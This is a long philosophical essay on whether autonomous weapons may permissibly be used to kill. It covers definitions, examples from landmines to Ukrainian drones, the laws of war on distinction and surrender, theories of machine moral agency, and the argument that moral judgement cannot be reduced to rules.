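# Moral agency and the permissibility of autonomous weapons

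## Autonomous weapons and the rules for killing in war

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human input once a person has activated it. Selecting a target means picking out a particular object or person to attack from everything the weapon's sensors register, and engaging it means attacking it. People build the weapon, choose when to use it and switch it on, but nobody approves the individual strike. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mostly for use against missiles, ships and vehicles. Most philosophers accept that an autonomous weapon is not a moral agent, meaning that it cannot recognise moral reasons, act on them or answer for what it does. Philosophers, lawyers and governments disagree about whether people may nevertheless use one to kill.

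### Selecting and engaging

The phrase "select and engage" was in use by 2013, when Heyns applied it to what he called lethal autonomous robotics in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) to the UN Human Rights Council. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use some version of it, and Lundgren and Wood call it the standard view in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

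A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence. A sequence of pre-defined steps can be enough, according to *What are LAWS?*, a guide to lethal autonomous weapon systems from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS (the group of government experts that discusses these weapons at the UN), counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator sets the parameters of the target. If a soldier sends a weapon to attack tanks in a certain valley, the soldier has chosen the kind of target, but the weapon still selects which tank to attack.

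An off switch makes no difference either. Military writers often sort weapons by whether a human is "in the loop" (must act before each attack), "on the loop" (can step in to stop one) or "out of the loop". *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats the difference between the last two as a matter of degree. A commander can turn off a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector, but a person reacts far more slowly than the gun.

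Definitions of autonomous weapons differ mostly because people use them for different purposes. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. By that definition, probably nobody had any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition for this reason, and the ministry has since softened the wording. In 2022 the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard offered another narrow definition, built around an artificial agent that can change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that reprogrammed itself in the field could never pass the legal review required of new weapons, so every autonomous weapon would be unlawful by definition. This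 objection seems too strong, since Taddeo and Blanchard treat such self-modification as optional, and even ordinary software changes its internal states. But the worry behind it is sound, because a definition should leave open whether autonomous weapons are morally permissible.

Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) uses a broad definition, covering any weapon that detects a target and applies force to it on the basis of sensor inputs "rather than an immediate human command". Governments have also argued over the word "lethal". Brazil, Ireland, Norway and many others hold that lethality is an effect of a weapon and not a characteristic of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The wording that the UN experts adopted in September 2026 nonetheless covers weapons that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and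 Wood reply that this excludes very little, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people when it lands on a town.

The standard definition is adequate for moral argument, and its breadth even helps because it includes the guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Anyone who holds that no machine may ever select and engage a target has to address those guns.

### From landmines to drones

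The landmine is the simplest case. Once armed, it explodes under whoever triggers it, whether soldier or farmer. Close-in ship defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx are far more selective. They track incoming objects and fire on those whose speed and heading mark them as a threat, so quickly that a sailor has little chance to intervene. An anti-radiation missile flies toward the radio signals from an enemy radar. Some anti-tank weapons use their own high-frequency radar to find armoured vehicles. The legal analysis *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, which defends many autonomous weapons as lawful, concedes that these weapons might strike heavy construction vehicles if civilians are using them in the area.

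A loitering munition is a flying warhead that circles over a set area until an operator or its own sensors locate a target, then dives into it. The type first appeared in the 1980s, according to UNODA. It counts as an autonomous weapon only when it uses its own sensors to choose the target. A similar distinction applies to the small attack drones now common in Ukraine. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone through the last stretch, so the attack can continue if jamming cuts the radio link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a human selects the target, but it may need only a software change to find targets itself.

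It is hard to establish how far armies have gone past that line. Kakissis reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that Russia and Ukraine both use AI-powered drones, and that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian news outlet AIN, describes Russian drones and missiles that lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after losing contact with the operator. It also cites a claim by Ukrainian intelligence that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets themselves. On the Ukrainian side, a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko is headlined "Found it, hit it. No operator any more". Human Rights Watch's *UN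 talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

Much of this evidence comes from one side of the war or from campaigners, and footage of a strike is not enough to tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Older systems such as interceptors and homing missiles, however, are in routine service. According to *Bombs, Bots*, the vast majority of autonomous weapons in use or under development are meant to destroy equipment rather than hunt individual people. States have so far agreed only to keep drafting rules until 2028, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

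### Whom soldiers may kill

Killing people is ordinarily among the worst wrongs, so anyone who thinks soldiers may kill has to explain why. Just war theorists, the philosophers who study when and how people may fight wars, usually start from liability. A person who is liable to attack has lost the right not to be attacked, so attacking them does not wrong them.

Traditional theorists such as Michael Walzer hold that combatants on both sides are liable to be killed, whether or not their cause is just, because they have made themselves dangerous to others. Revisionists such as Jeff McMahan tie liability to moral responsibility for an unjust threat. On their view, a soldier who defends her country against unjust aggression has done nothing to lose her rights, while the aggressor's soldiers usually have, and in principle some civilians might be liable too. A sensor that recognises uniforms does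 not detect liability in this revisionist sense. Human soldiers cannot tell from a uniform who is liable either, which is one reason many revisionists accept laws of war that treat both sides alike.

Those laws, also known as international humanitarian law, follow the traditional pattern. The main rules on targeting appear in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The basic rule, called distinction, requires soldiers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

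Distinction does not rule out attacks that will foreseeably kill civilians. Proportionality limits such attacks by requiring that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Under the necessity principle, even proportionate harm is wrong if the attacker could have achieved the same end with less harm. The law expresses this idea as a duty of precaution, under which attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets and must choose weapons and methods with the aim of minimising harm to civilians.

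*Bombs, Bots* shows how these rules interact in an imagined attack on an enemy headquarters in a city, a target so important that up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. Between five and ten civilians are usually inside. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An autonomous drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and probably three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The article concludes that the attacker must prefer the drone because it would do less harm.

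One might object that the bomb kills civilians as a side effect, whereas the drone picks them out, which the principle of distinction forbids. The article answers that machines only execute processes, that people do the attacking, and that the attacker here has directed the drone at a headquarters. This answer fits a body of law that addresses people's conduct, but it means that people must do all the verifying and weighing before launch, when they cannot yet know what the weapon will encounter.

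The protocol also protects enemy soldiers who are hors de combat, or out of the fight. Article 41 covers anyone in the power of the other side, anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, and anyone too wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided that they do not attempt a hostile act or try to escape. A soldier can surrender by laying down arms and raising both hands, or by showing a white flag, and a pilot can do so by waggling the aircraft's wings. The protection extends to people whom an attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, which courts judge by the information reasonably available at the time. A pilot strafing a trench therefore has a lighter duty than an infantryman clearing it, because the pilot cannot hear a wounded man scream.

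*Bombs, Bots* applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons, so the standard of care varies with a weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting. This may be too generous, because somebody chose to send a weapon with those sensors, and the protocol's wording of the duty to pick the less harmful weapon covers harm to civilians, not to enemy soldiers.

### Sorting the objections

Some objections to autonomous weapons are contingent, meaning that they depend on facts that could change, such as the present state of the technology. For example, a more accurate drone would answer the objection that a drone mistakes mops for rifles. Other objections are in-principle, meaning that they would still hold if the technology worked perfectly. Someone who thinks that death at the hands of a machine is an affront to human dignity has no reason to change their mind when the error rate falls.

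Objections also differ in strength. An absolute prohibition forbids an act whatever the circumstances, while a pro tanto reason counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by other reasons. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to turn up. The need to help a car crash victim outweighs it, though one still owes the friend an explanation.

An in-principle objection need not be absolute. Perhaps letting a machine select a human target is always wrong in one respect, however well the machine works, but is still the right choice when the alternative is a bomb that would kill twice as many civilians. A contingent objection, meanwhile, can be decisive for the time being. If no available weapon can tell fighters from civilians in a crowded market, it is impermissible to release one there.

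Public statements often leave the strength of an objection unclear. Since 2018, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, which sounds like an absolute objection in principle. His 2023 recommendation, as UNODA summarises it, was narrower. He asked states to prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used lawfully, and to regulate other autonomous weapons.

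### A crew that may be surrendering

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles in a set area for thirty minutes. The area is open farmland with no civilians, and enemy armour is moving through it. Twenty minutes in, the munition detects a vehicle that matches its target profile. The vehicle has stopped, with a hatch open and its gun pointing to the rear. One of the crew is standing on the hull with an arm raised, holding something pale. The crew may be surrendering, or they may be signalling to another vehicle behind the trees. The munition's program has no means of distinguishing the two, and no human is watching.

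This munition is an autonomous weapon by the standard definition, since the commander chose the kind of target, the place and the time, and the munition selects the vehicle. The limits on target type, area and duration are of the sort that the GGE on LAWS recommend. The munition would apparently also satisfy the stricter rules that the ICRC (2026) proposed in August, which would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and restrict others to objects that are military by nature. Lundgren and Wood observe that aiming at vehicles rather than people greatly simplifies the moral and legal questions. That is true here up to a point, because an armoured vehicle is a military objective and there is no civilian harm to weigh.

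But there are people inside, and if they are clearly surrendering, they are hors de combat. The munition would then kill people who, on the traditional view, are no longer liable to attack. It is harder to say whether anyone *should* have recognised the surrender, because the commander released the munition twenty minutes earlier and the only thing monitoring the scene is a sensor built to recognise hulls.

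Better equipment would solve part of this problem. According to *Bombs, Bots*, machines can already reliably recognise some patterns of surrender, such as soldiers laying down their arms and raising their hands, and some existing platforms have this capability. But recognising patterns may not be enough in the case of the man on the hull, because soldiers sometimes feign surrender. A sergeant watching him would have to work out what the pale cloth meant, weigh the risk to her own side against the lives of the crew, and perhaps hold fire for a minute to see what the crew did next.

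## Moral agency and its degrees

A sergeant who holds fire for a minute and a munition that dives on a vehicle both act without waiting for instructions, so people call both autonomous. The word means different things in the two cases. The munition has what an essay in E-International Relations calls "operational autonomy", the ability to carry out a particular task without help from an operator. Moral autonomy is the ability to act on reasons that one can assess for oneself and reject if they turn out to be bad.

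*Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby 2021) describes the same difference as one between acting autonomously and having autonomy. A soldier can always refuse an order, and armies expect soldiers to refuse unlawful ones, whereas a munition can break off an attack only because somebody gave it a condition for doing so. More operational autonomy does not change this. A munition that could search a province for a week would need far less supervision than one that searches a few fields for thirty minutes, but it would be no better able to consider whether it ought to attack.

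Bellaby considers a machine really autonomous only if it can re-examine every assumption it started with, including the logic it uses to examine them. Probably no soldier could meet that standard. It seems enough that an agent can question the reasons relevant to the case at hand, which the sergeant can do and the munition cannot.

### Two classifications

Many machines fall between a hammer and a sergeant in their degree of moral agency. The philosopher James Moor (2007) sorts ethical agents into four classes in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*.

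An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples include a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design as fixed responses, like the cockpit alarm that warns a pilot who is flying too close to the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can also do this, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

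The loitering munition over the farmland is clearly an ethical impact agent, since it kills people. It is also, barely, an implicit ethical agent. Its target profile excludes cars and tractors, and it stops searching after thirty minutes. These limits protect people whether or not anyone chose them for that reason. If engineers added software that detects raised hands and calls off the attack, the munition would become a better implicit agent, but it would still be an implicit one, because it would be giving a fixed response to a fixed cue. To be an explicit agent, it would have to work through the ambiguous case, as the sergeant does. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

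Moor called explicit ethical agents futuristic. That is out of date for software in general, since language models can now identify the moral considerations in an unfamiliar case and argue for a verdict, however good or bad their judgement is. Moor proposed to treat the ability to justify decisions as the evidence that a machine is such an agent. But he adds in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that competence does not settle whether people should let a machine decide. A robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, and she might still reasonably want to choose it herself.

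The other classification, from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, places machines along two dimensions, autonomy (what the machine has the power to do) and ethical sensitivity (how far its behaviour depends on morally relevant information). Yale Scientific illustrates the scheme with a hammer, which has neither, and a thermostat, which is sensitive to temperature and can turn on a furnace. Operational morality is at the low end of both dimensions, where the designers have settled in advance how the machine will respond. A machine with functional morality can itself assess and respond to moral challenges, and full moral agency is at the far end.

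On this scheme, the munition has a good deal of autonomy but almost no ethical sensitivity, and its morality is operational. That works as long as the designers have foreseen the situations the munition will meet. Wallach says in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that designers can foresee every situation only in simple applications, and that a robot likely to meet unforeseen circumstances needs some way to evaluate its options. Nobody designed the munition for a man standing on a hull with a pale cloth, so its operational morality does not cover this case.

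The two schemes do not match exactly. Wallach and Allen credit an aircraft's autopilot with some functional morality, while in Moor's terms it is only an implicit agent. The two schemes would probably classify a munition with surrender-detecting software in the same way. A claim that a weapon has "functional morality" may therefore refer to very modest abilities.

Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. The objection is fair for the watch, but calling a weapon an "ethical agent" matters little as long as nobody takes the term to mean something that can be blamed.

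### Ten conditions for bearing duties

Moor, Wallach and Allen grade machines mainly by what they can do. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins ask what a being must be like to have duties at all. They need the answer for their argument that soldiers cannot cede to a machine the right to target them. They list five conditions for the capacity to be morally responsible and five more for moral maturity. They do not apply the list to present weapons, but one can apply it to the munition and to a much more sophisticated successor.

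1. *The agent can voluntarily engage in intentional action.* The munition pursues a target, but it is neither willing nor unwilling to do so. A sophisticated weapon might have states that play the role of intentions. Whether these would be intentions is disputed.
2. *The agent is physically free to act or refrain.* Both weapons meet this condition in a plain mechanical sense, since nothing prevents them from diving or from continuing to circle.
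3. *The agent has a basic understanding of how its actions affect people and things.* The munition's software represents hulls, and the crew do not figure in it. A sophisticated weapon could predict who would die in a strike, which is at least a functional equivalent of understanding.
4. *The agent can form an intention about a specific action and carry it out.* Selecting one vehicle and diving on it is a thin version of this. A weapon that made a plan, revised it and sometimes dropped it would have a much fuller one.
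5. *The agent can form intentions in response to reasons that it recognises.* The munition responds to a shape that its designers had reasons to care about. A sophisticated weapon could respond to surrender, injury and the presence of children just as a conscientious soldier would. It is disputed whether it would thereby recognise a reason.
6. *The agent can largely control its impulses.* Skerker and colleagues set this condition aside, because robots have no impulses of the relevant sort.
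7. *The agent has morally significant interests.* The munition has none. A successor might protect itself from damage, but self-protection does not show that anything matters to it.
8. *The agent appreciates the rights and duties that bear on its own and others' interests.* The munition does not. A sophisticated weapon could apply the rules of war correctly, and it is disputed whether this would amount to appreciating them.
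9. *The agent can judge when duty requires it to restrain the pursuit of its own interests.* A landlord, for instance, understands that she may not build on somebody else's building. A sophisticated weapon could give up a programmed goal to spare civilians, but if it has no interests, it is not restraining any.
10. *The agent can weigh whether to exercise its rights when doing so is permitted but affects others.* The same landlord might delay evicting a tenant who has fallen behind on the rent through illness. Skerker and colleagues set this condition aside too, because whether a weapon could have a right to kill is the question they are trying to answer.

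The present munition therefore fully meets one condition and has weak counterparts of one or two others. Skerker and colleagues grant that its successor could have functional equivalents of everything needed for responsibility, so that it would act just as a responsible agent acts. They base their case against it on moral maturity, and mainly on interests and the appreciation of rights.

It is a pity that they drop the tenth condition, because it describes something good soldiers do. If the signs of surrender are unclear, the sergeant may be entitled to fire, but she may still choose not to. An engineer could program a weapon to be more cautious than the law requires, but then the engineer, not the weapon, would have done the weighing, before there was a man on the hull.

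Skerker and colleagues argue that even a sophisticated weapon could not appreciate rights, because a person grasps the value of another's life by first valuing her own. She knows that she will die, and she has chosen projects, struggled with them and been hurt when they failed. This lets her see that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. On their account, a machine that has never had anything at stake can follow a rule against killing prisoners, but it cannot tell that this rule differs in kind from a rule about matching shirts and ties. They think it is worse off in this respect than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

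### Whether a moral agent must feel anything

This answer assumes that moral agency needs experience, or what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. Others share this assumption, including Carissa Véliz, who calls algorithms "moral zombies" and holds that an agent must feel the pull of moral reasons.

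In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues against the view that moral agency requires consciousness. She considers four capacities that moral agency most plausibly requires and asks whether each could exist without experience.

The first is intentional action, which on the standard theory requires beliefs, desires and intentions. These need not involve any feeling. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack a passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. The second is having moral concepts. Even for pain, which looks like a hard case, people have a third-person concept that they use when thinking about someone else's pain. A being with only this concept could know that those in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad. According to Semler, that is enough for the being to know its obligations.

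The third capacity Semler describes is responsiveness to moral reasons. The agent must notice morally relevant features, count them for or against an action, and decide differently when those features differ. Humans often do this with the help of feelings, but Semler warns against assuming that feelings are necessary. If we learned that someone had made many sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons. The last capacity is moral understanding, which Semler describes with a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. These also seem to be reasoning abilities.

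The sharpest disagreement is over what counts as grasping a moral concept. Raffaele Rodogno compares moral wrongness to the colour red. A blind person with a device that identifies light frequencies could say which things are red, but she would miss the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how colours look. Likewise, Rodogno argues, someone who has never felt moral emotions does not fully grasp what "wrong" means. Semler replies that the blind person still has a concept of red, even if it is incomplete, and that she can learn that blue calms people without ever being calmed by it.

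Semler seems right that an agent can respond to reasons without having experiences. Humans may learn to value other lives only after valuing their own, but it would take a further argument to show that every agent must. Her case is weaker against the view that an agent needs a stake of its own. Her four capacities give the robot nothing to lose, so they will not persuade someone who thinks that duties hold only between beings with something to lose. Skerker and colleagues deny that sadistic sociopaths bear duties, whereas Semler suggests that psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents. Most of us blame a psychopath who kills, so we already seem to accept moral agency without much fellow feeling, although a psychopath is still conscious.

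Some versions of the requirement include more than consciousness. Skerker and colleagues say that a duty-bearer must have the capacity to suffer over the decision to take a life. They refer to a capacity because, they concede, an experienced soldier may kill without much emotion. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who require a combatant to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice.

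Fenoglio (2026), writing about language models in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that accountability is a position in a social practice rather than a capacity. People in this practice challenge one another, demand justifications and impose sanctions. On this view, no test of a machine's abilities could show that it holds such a position, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might give it one. The view fits the way people acquire offices and debts, but it fits less well with the fact that we excuse small children because they lack certain abilities.

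None of this affects the munition over the farmland. It fails Semler's functional tests as clearly as it fails the test of experience.

### Synthetic moral agents

The example of organisations also casts doubt on the view that moral agency requires consciousness. People assign duties to states and companies and blame them for breaching those duties, even though a company feels nothing. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) bases her account of machines on a comparison with organisations. She defines moral agents as beings that can deliberate, reflect on their actions and reasons, and act on the result. Most states qualify because they have procedures for gathering information, making decisions and revising their own rules.

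Semler anticipates the objection that organisations contain conscious people, so consciousness may still contribute to their moral agency. Erskine's comparison therefore shows that an agent need not itself be conscious, but it does not show that moral agency could exist in a world without any consciousness.

Erskine calls a machine that met her criteria a synthetic moral agent. She thinks none exists yet, mainly because existing machines lack the necessary autonomy. A ship defence system such as the Phalanx has only reactive autonomy. A synthetic moral agent would need reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides it and to genuinely choose to do otherwise. Until a machine has this ability, its plans remain those of its engineers, programmers and operators.

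Learning alone does not meet this standard. When engineers retrain a target classifier on new images, its internal settings change, but the engineers have decided what counts as a mistake. Some recent work on language models comes closer. Fenoglio describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey, who inserted representations of known concepts into a model's internal activity and checked whether its reports about itself changed accordingly. Lindsey found a limited and highly unreliable form of introspective awareness. Reflection would need the ability to report on an internal state, though that ability is still some way short of rejecting a reason.

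The synthetic agents Erskine describes would have duties, but no one would owe duties to them. She compares them to corporations, which people may dissolve without wronging them. This conflicts with the view of Skerker and colleagues that only beings with morally significant interests can have duties. Erskine also warns that people are bad at telling which machines have interests. In one military test, a robot built to clear mines by stepping on them lost leg after leg and kept dragging itself forward, until the colonel in charge stopped the exercise and called it inhumane.

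### Whether the weapon decides anything

Michael Robillard thinks much of this debate starts from a confusion. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them, and that this idea is incoherent. As Skerker and colleagues summarise his view, the weapon carries out conditional orders that people programmed into it and makes no decisions of its own. The farmland munition's order might be to attack a vehicle if it matches a given profile and is in a given area within a given thirty-minute period.

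Robillard (2017) presents a dilemma in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. If the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense, it can bear responsibility and may have rights, so switching it off could wrong it. If it is not an agent, we should look to the people who built and used it. He compares the weapon to an institution that follows a set procedure, and says it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out the procedure.

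Machine learning makes the idea of conditional orders harder to accept. Programmers write each condition in a hand-written program, but a trained classifier learns the condition that separates a tank from a bulldozer, using examples and a measure of error that engineers chose. The engineers may be unable to say what that condition is. A reader's comment beneath Robillard's post makes a similar point and adds that so many people contribute to the training and the firing rules that it becomes very difficult to say whose decision the result was. Programs that taught themselves the board game Go are a strong example, since they play far better than their designers and make moves the designers could not have predicted.

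Robillard concedes that learning algorithms might make a weapon's decisions truly its own, but says that the weapon would then be a genuine agent. Skerker and colleagues leave the technical question open but object to how large a role he gives designers. They argue that if a weapon's designers were the ones doing the killing, soldiers threatened by an aircraft could permissibly target a retired engineer who had worked on it thirty years earlier.

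The reply from machine learning succeeds against part of Robillard's view, because it is not literally true that a trained weapon only carries out its designers' decisions. But it does not follow that the weapon itself makes decisions in any morally relevant sense, since a roulette wheel is also unpredictable and decides nothing. Bellaby says that a trained system extrapolates, making a best guess about cases that were not in its training data, and that this can look like deciding for itself.

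Robillard's dilemma also leaves out the familiar possibility that something can make a choice without being a moral agent. A police dog released into a crowd picks whom to bite. The handler does not make that choice, and the dog is not morally responsible for it. This is coherent, and we can easily ask whether the handler should have released the dog. An autonomous weapon can likewise select a target that no person selected, without being a moral agent.

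### Limited moral capacities

Good conduct does not show that a weapon is a moral agent. Skerker and colleagues distinguish mistakes about the facts, such as taking a camera for a gun, from mistakes in execution, such as reacting too slowly, and mistakes in moral judgement. A weapon could make far fewer factual and execution mistakes than soldiers do, and so follow the laws of war at least as well, while lacking some of the capacities that moral agency requires.

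An autonomous weapon has limited moral capacities if it can detect some morally relevant features of a situation and change its behaviour in response, within the range its design or training covers, but cannot assess whether its responses are justified or answer for what it does. This definition applies whether or not the weapon is conscious. The munition over the farmland barely qualifies, because it can only distinguish armoured vehicles from other things. A version that detected raised hands and broke off its attack would clearly qualify. A far more capable weapon that weighed civilian lives against military advantage would also qualify, as long as it could not assess whether the weights it used were justified.

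## The thesis that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules

According to the anti-codifiability thesis, no finite set of rules that a machine could apply mechanically captures moral judgement. If this is true, engineers could not write down everything a good sergeant knows about weighing civilian lives against military advantage and program a weapon to apply it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use the thesis to make an argument against autonomous weapons that they think no improvement in technology could answer.

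To capture moral judgement, the rules would have to give the right verdict in every case, including cases nobody had foreseen. The list would have to be finite, since an engineer could not implement an endless one. Applying the rules mechanically means applying them without using discretion. *The 2023 Elson Ethics Lecture*, published by St George's House, describes algorithms in this way, as procedures in which every step is precisely determined.

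Suppose a programmer gives the farmland munition the rule "do not attack a vehicle if one of the crew is showing a white cloth". The man on the hull may be signalling to another vehicle, so the programmer adds "unless other enemy vehicles nearby are still fighting". But a crew can surrender while its neighbours fight on, so this exception needs an exception of its own. If the anti-codifiability thesis is true, the programmer will never finish adding exceptions, though each case may still have a right answer. The thesis's best-known defenders think a good person can often see what to do, even though nobody can fully state how they do it.

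### From Aristotle to particularism

Aristotle warned against seeking more exactness in ethics than the subject allows. He thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part" and that judgement about particular cases "depends on perception". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) suggests that he might reasonably count as the forefather of particularism, the family of views that deny moral principles a central role, though scholars dispute whether he was a particularist himself. He also thought that laws, because they have to be written in general terms, sometimes get a particular case wrong, and that someone should then correct the law as the legislator would have done if present. The programmer of an autonomous weapon also has to write general instructions in advance, but nobody is on hand to correct them when they get a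 case wrong.

The modern version of the thesis comes from John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell rejects the idea that moral thinking works like deduction, with a kind person inferring what to do from a general principle and a fact about the situation. Such deduction requires a principle that somebody could state, and McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook would fit into such principles. He argues that anyone who mechanically applied a moral code, however subtle, would sooner or later reach a verdict that the code's own writer thought wrong, and not necessarily because the writer had changed their mind.

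McDowell's kind person has a trained sensitivity instead of a code. Suppose she is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome comfort. She cares about her friends and likes parties, and no ranking made in advance would tell her which concern should come first in every situation. But here she sees her friend's trouble as the fact that matters, and the party stops counting as a reason at all. For McDowell, judgement lies largely in seeing which fact is salient. The sergeant does something similar when she notices the pale cloth and stops thinking about what a good target the vehicle makes.

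McDowell argues that moral judgement can be more than guesswork without resting on rules at some deeper level. He uses an example from Wittgenstein, in which a pupil who has correctly added 2 all the way to 1000 continues with 1004 and 1008, convinced that he is going on in the same way. Nothing he had said or done before ruled this out. We are rightly confident that most people will not do it, but McDowell thinks our confidence comes from shared human ways of seeing what is similar to what, not from knowledge of a mental mechanism that produces the answers. If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of similarity, it is no objection to moral judgement that it does too.

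This removes an objection to the thesis but does little to establish it. Arithmetic can be codified. McDowell agrees that we can state the rule for the number series, and a cheap calculator will continue it past 1000 without sharing any human way of life. So the example gives us no reason to expect a machine to go wrong in moral cases. That expectation has to rest on the claim that moral codes always meet counterexamples, which McDowell supports mostly by appealing to how things look "to an unprejudiced eye". Many people share that impression, and the history of attempted codes supports it, but his argument is still an appeal to plausibility.

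Jonathan Dancy, the most radical of the particularists, offers more of an argument, starting from what he calls the holism of reasons. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, explains that a consideration that is a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. Illegality usually counts against an act, but it can count in favour if the law interferes in people's private lives and the act is a protest. In battle, an enemy's raised arm is normally a reason to hold fire, but it may be a reason to shoot if his unit has been using raised arms to start ambushes. Dancy concludes that principles are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need, and that they might even lead to mistakes.

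Margaret Little wrote in 2000 that no finite or helpful statement could spell out the context on which an act's moral meaning depends, but she does not think generalisations are useless. With Mark Lance, she later argued that "lying is wrong" is true of lying under normal or privileged conditions. In a game where deception is part of the fun, the generalisation does not apply. On this view, people need skill to tell which conditions they are in.

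### Three claims about rules

People who deny that morality is a matter of rules may mean very different things. The boldest claim is that there are no true moral principles at all. This is hard to believe because, as Chappell points out in *Virtues and rules*, the fact that an act would be torturing babies always counts against it.

Richard Holton has described a more moderate view, on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

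The most modest claim is that applying any moral principle takes judgement, even if the list of principles is complete. Many of the great defenders of moral principles can accept this. John Stuart Mill thought that acts are right insofar as they promote happiness, but he also held that human affairs are too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions. These views are consistent because a principle can explain what makes acts right without being much use as a guide. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but does not help an investor choose which shares to buy.

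Defenders of moral principles usually think that principles work in combination with judgement, according to O'Neill's *Universalism and particularism* (1998). W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises and showing gratitude, but gave no formula for cases in which they conflict. He thought that one has to study the situation and form an opinion about which duty is more pressing. Brad Hooker, who judges acts by the rules that it would be best for people in general to accept, says that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and interpretation. Kantians test the principle behind an action by asking whether everyone could act on it, but they first have to judge which description of the action to test. They also recognise duties, such as helping others, that leave open whom to help and how much. O'Neill adds that neither defenders of principles nor their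 opponents have found it easy to explain how judgement works.

Purves and colleagues cite Mill, Ross, Hooker and the Kantians to show how widely philosophers accept that morality requires judgement. This agreement supports the anti-codifiability thesis less than it seems to. Even if people need judgement to apply a principle, that judgement may follow further rules they are unaware of. Fluent speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without consulting a rule, yet grammar may still be governed by rules. The anti-codifiability thesis requires the further claim that moral judgement does not follow such hidden rules, and a follower of Mill or Kant need not agree.

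### The argument against autonomous weapons

The philosopher John Danaher set out the argument of Purves and colleagues in three steps on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions in 2015. In the terms used here, they are:

1. An autonomous weapon can make moral judgements only if a finite set of mechanically applicable rules can capture moral judgement.
2. No such set of rules can capture moral judgement.
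3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot make moral judgements.

This does not yet show that there is anything wrong with using the weapon. A rifle cannot make moral judgements either. The argument needs three more steps:

4. Whatever chooses whom to kill in war must be able to make moral judgements.
5. An autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill.
6. Therefore, there is a strong moral reason against using an autonomous weapon to kill.

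Purves and colleagues refer to a reason in their conclusion because they do not want an absolute prohibition. They think the reason is strong but pro tanto.

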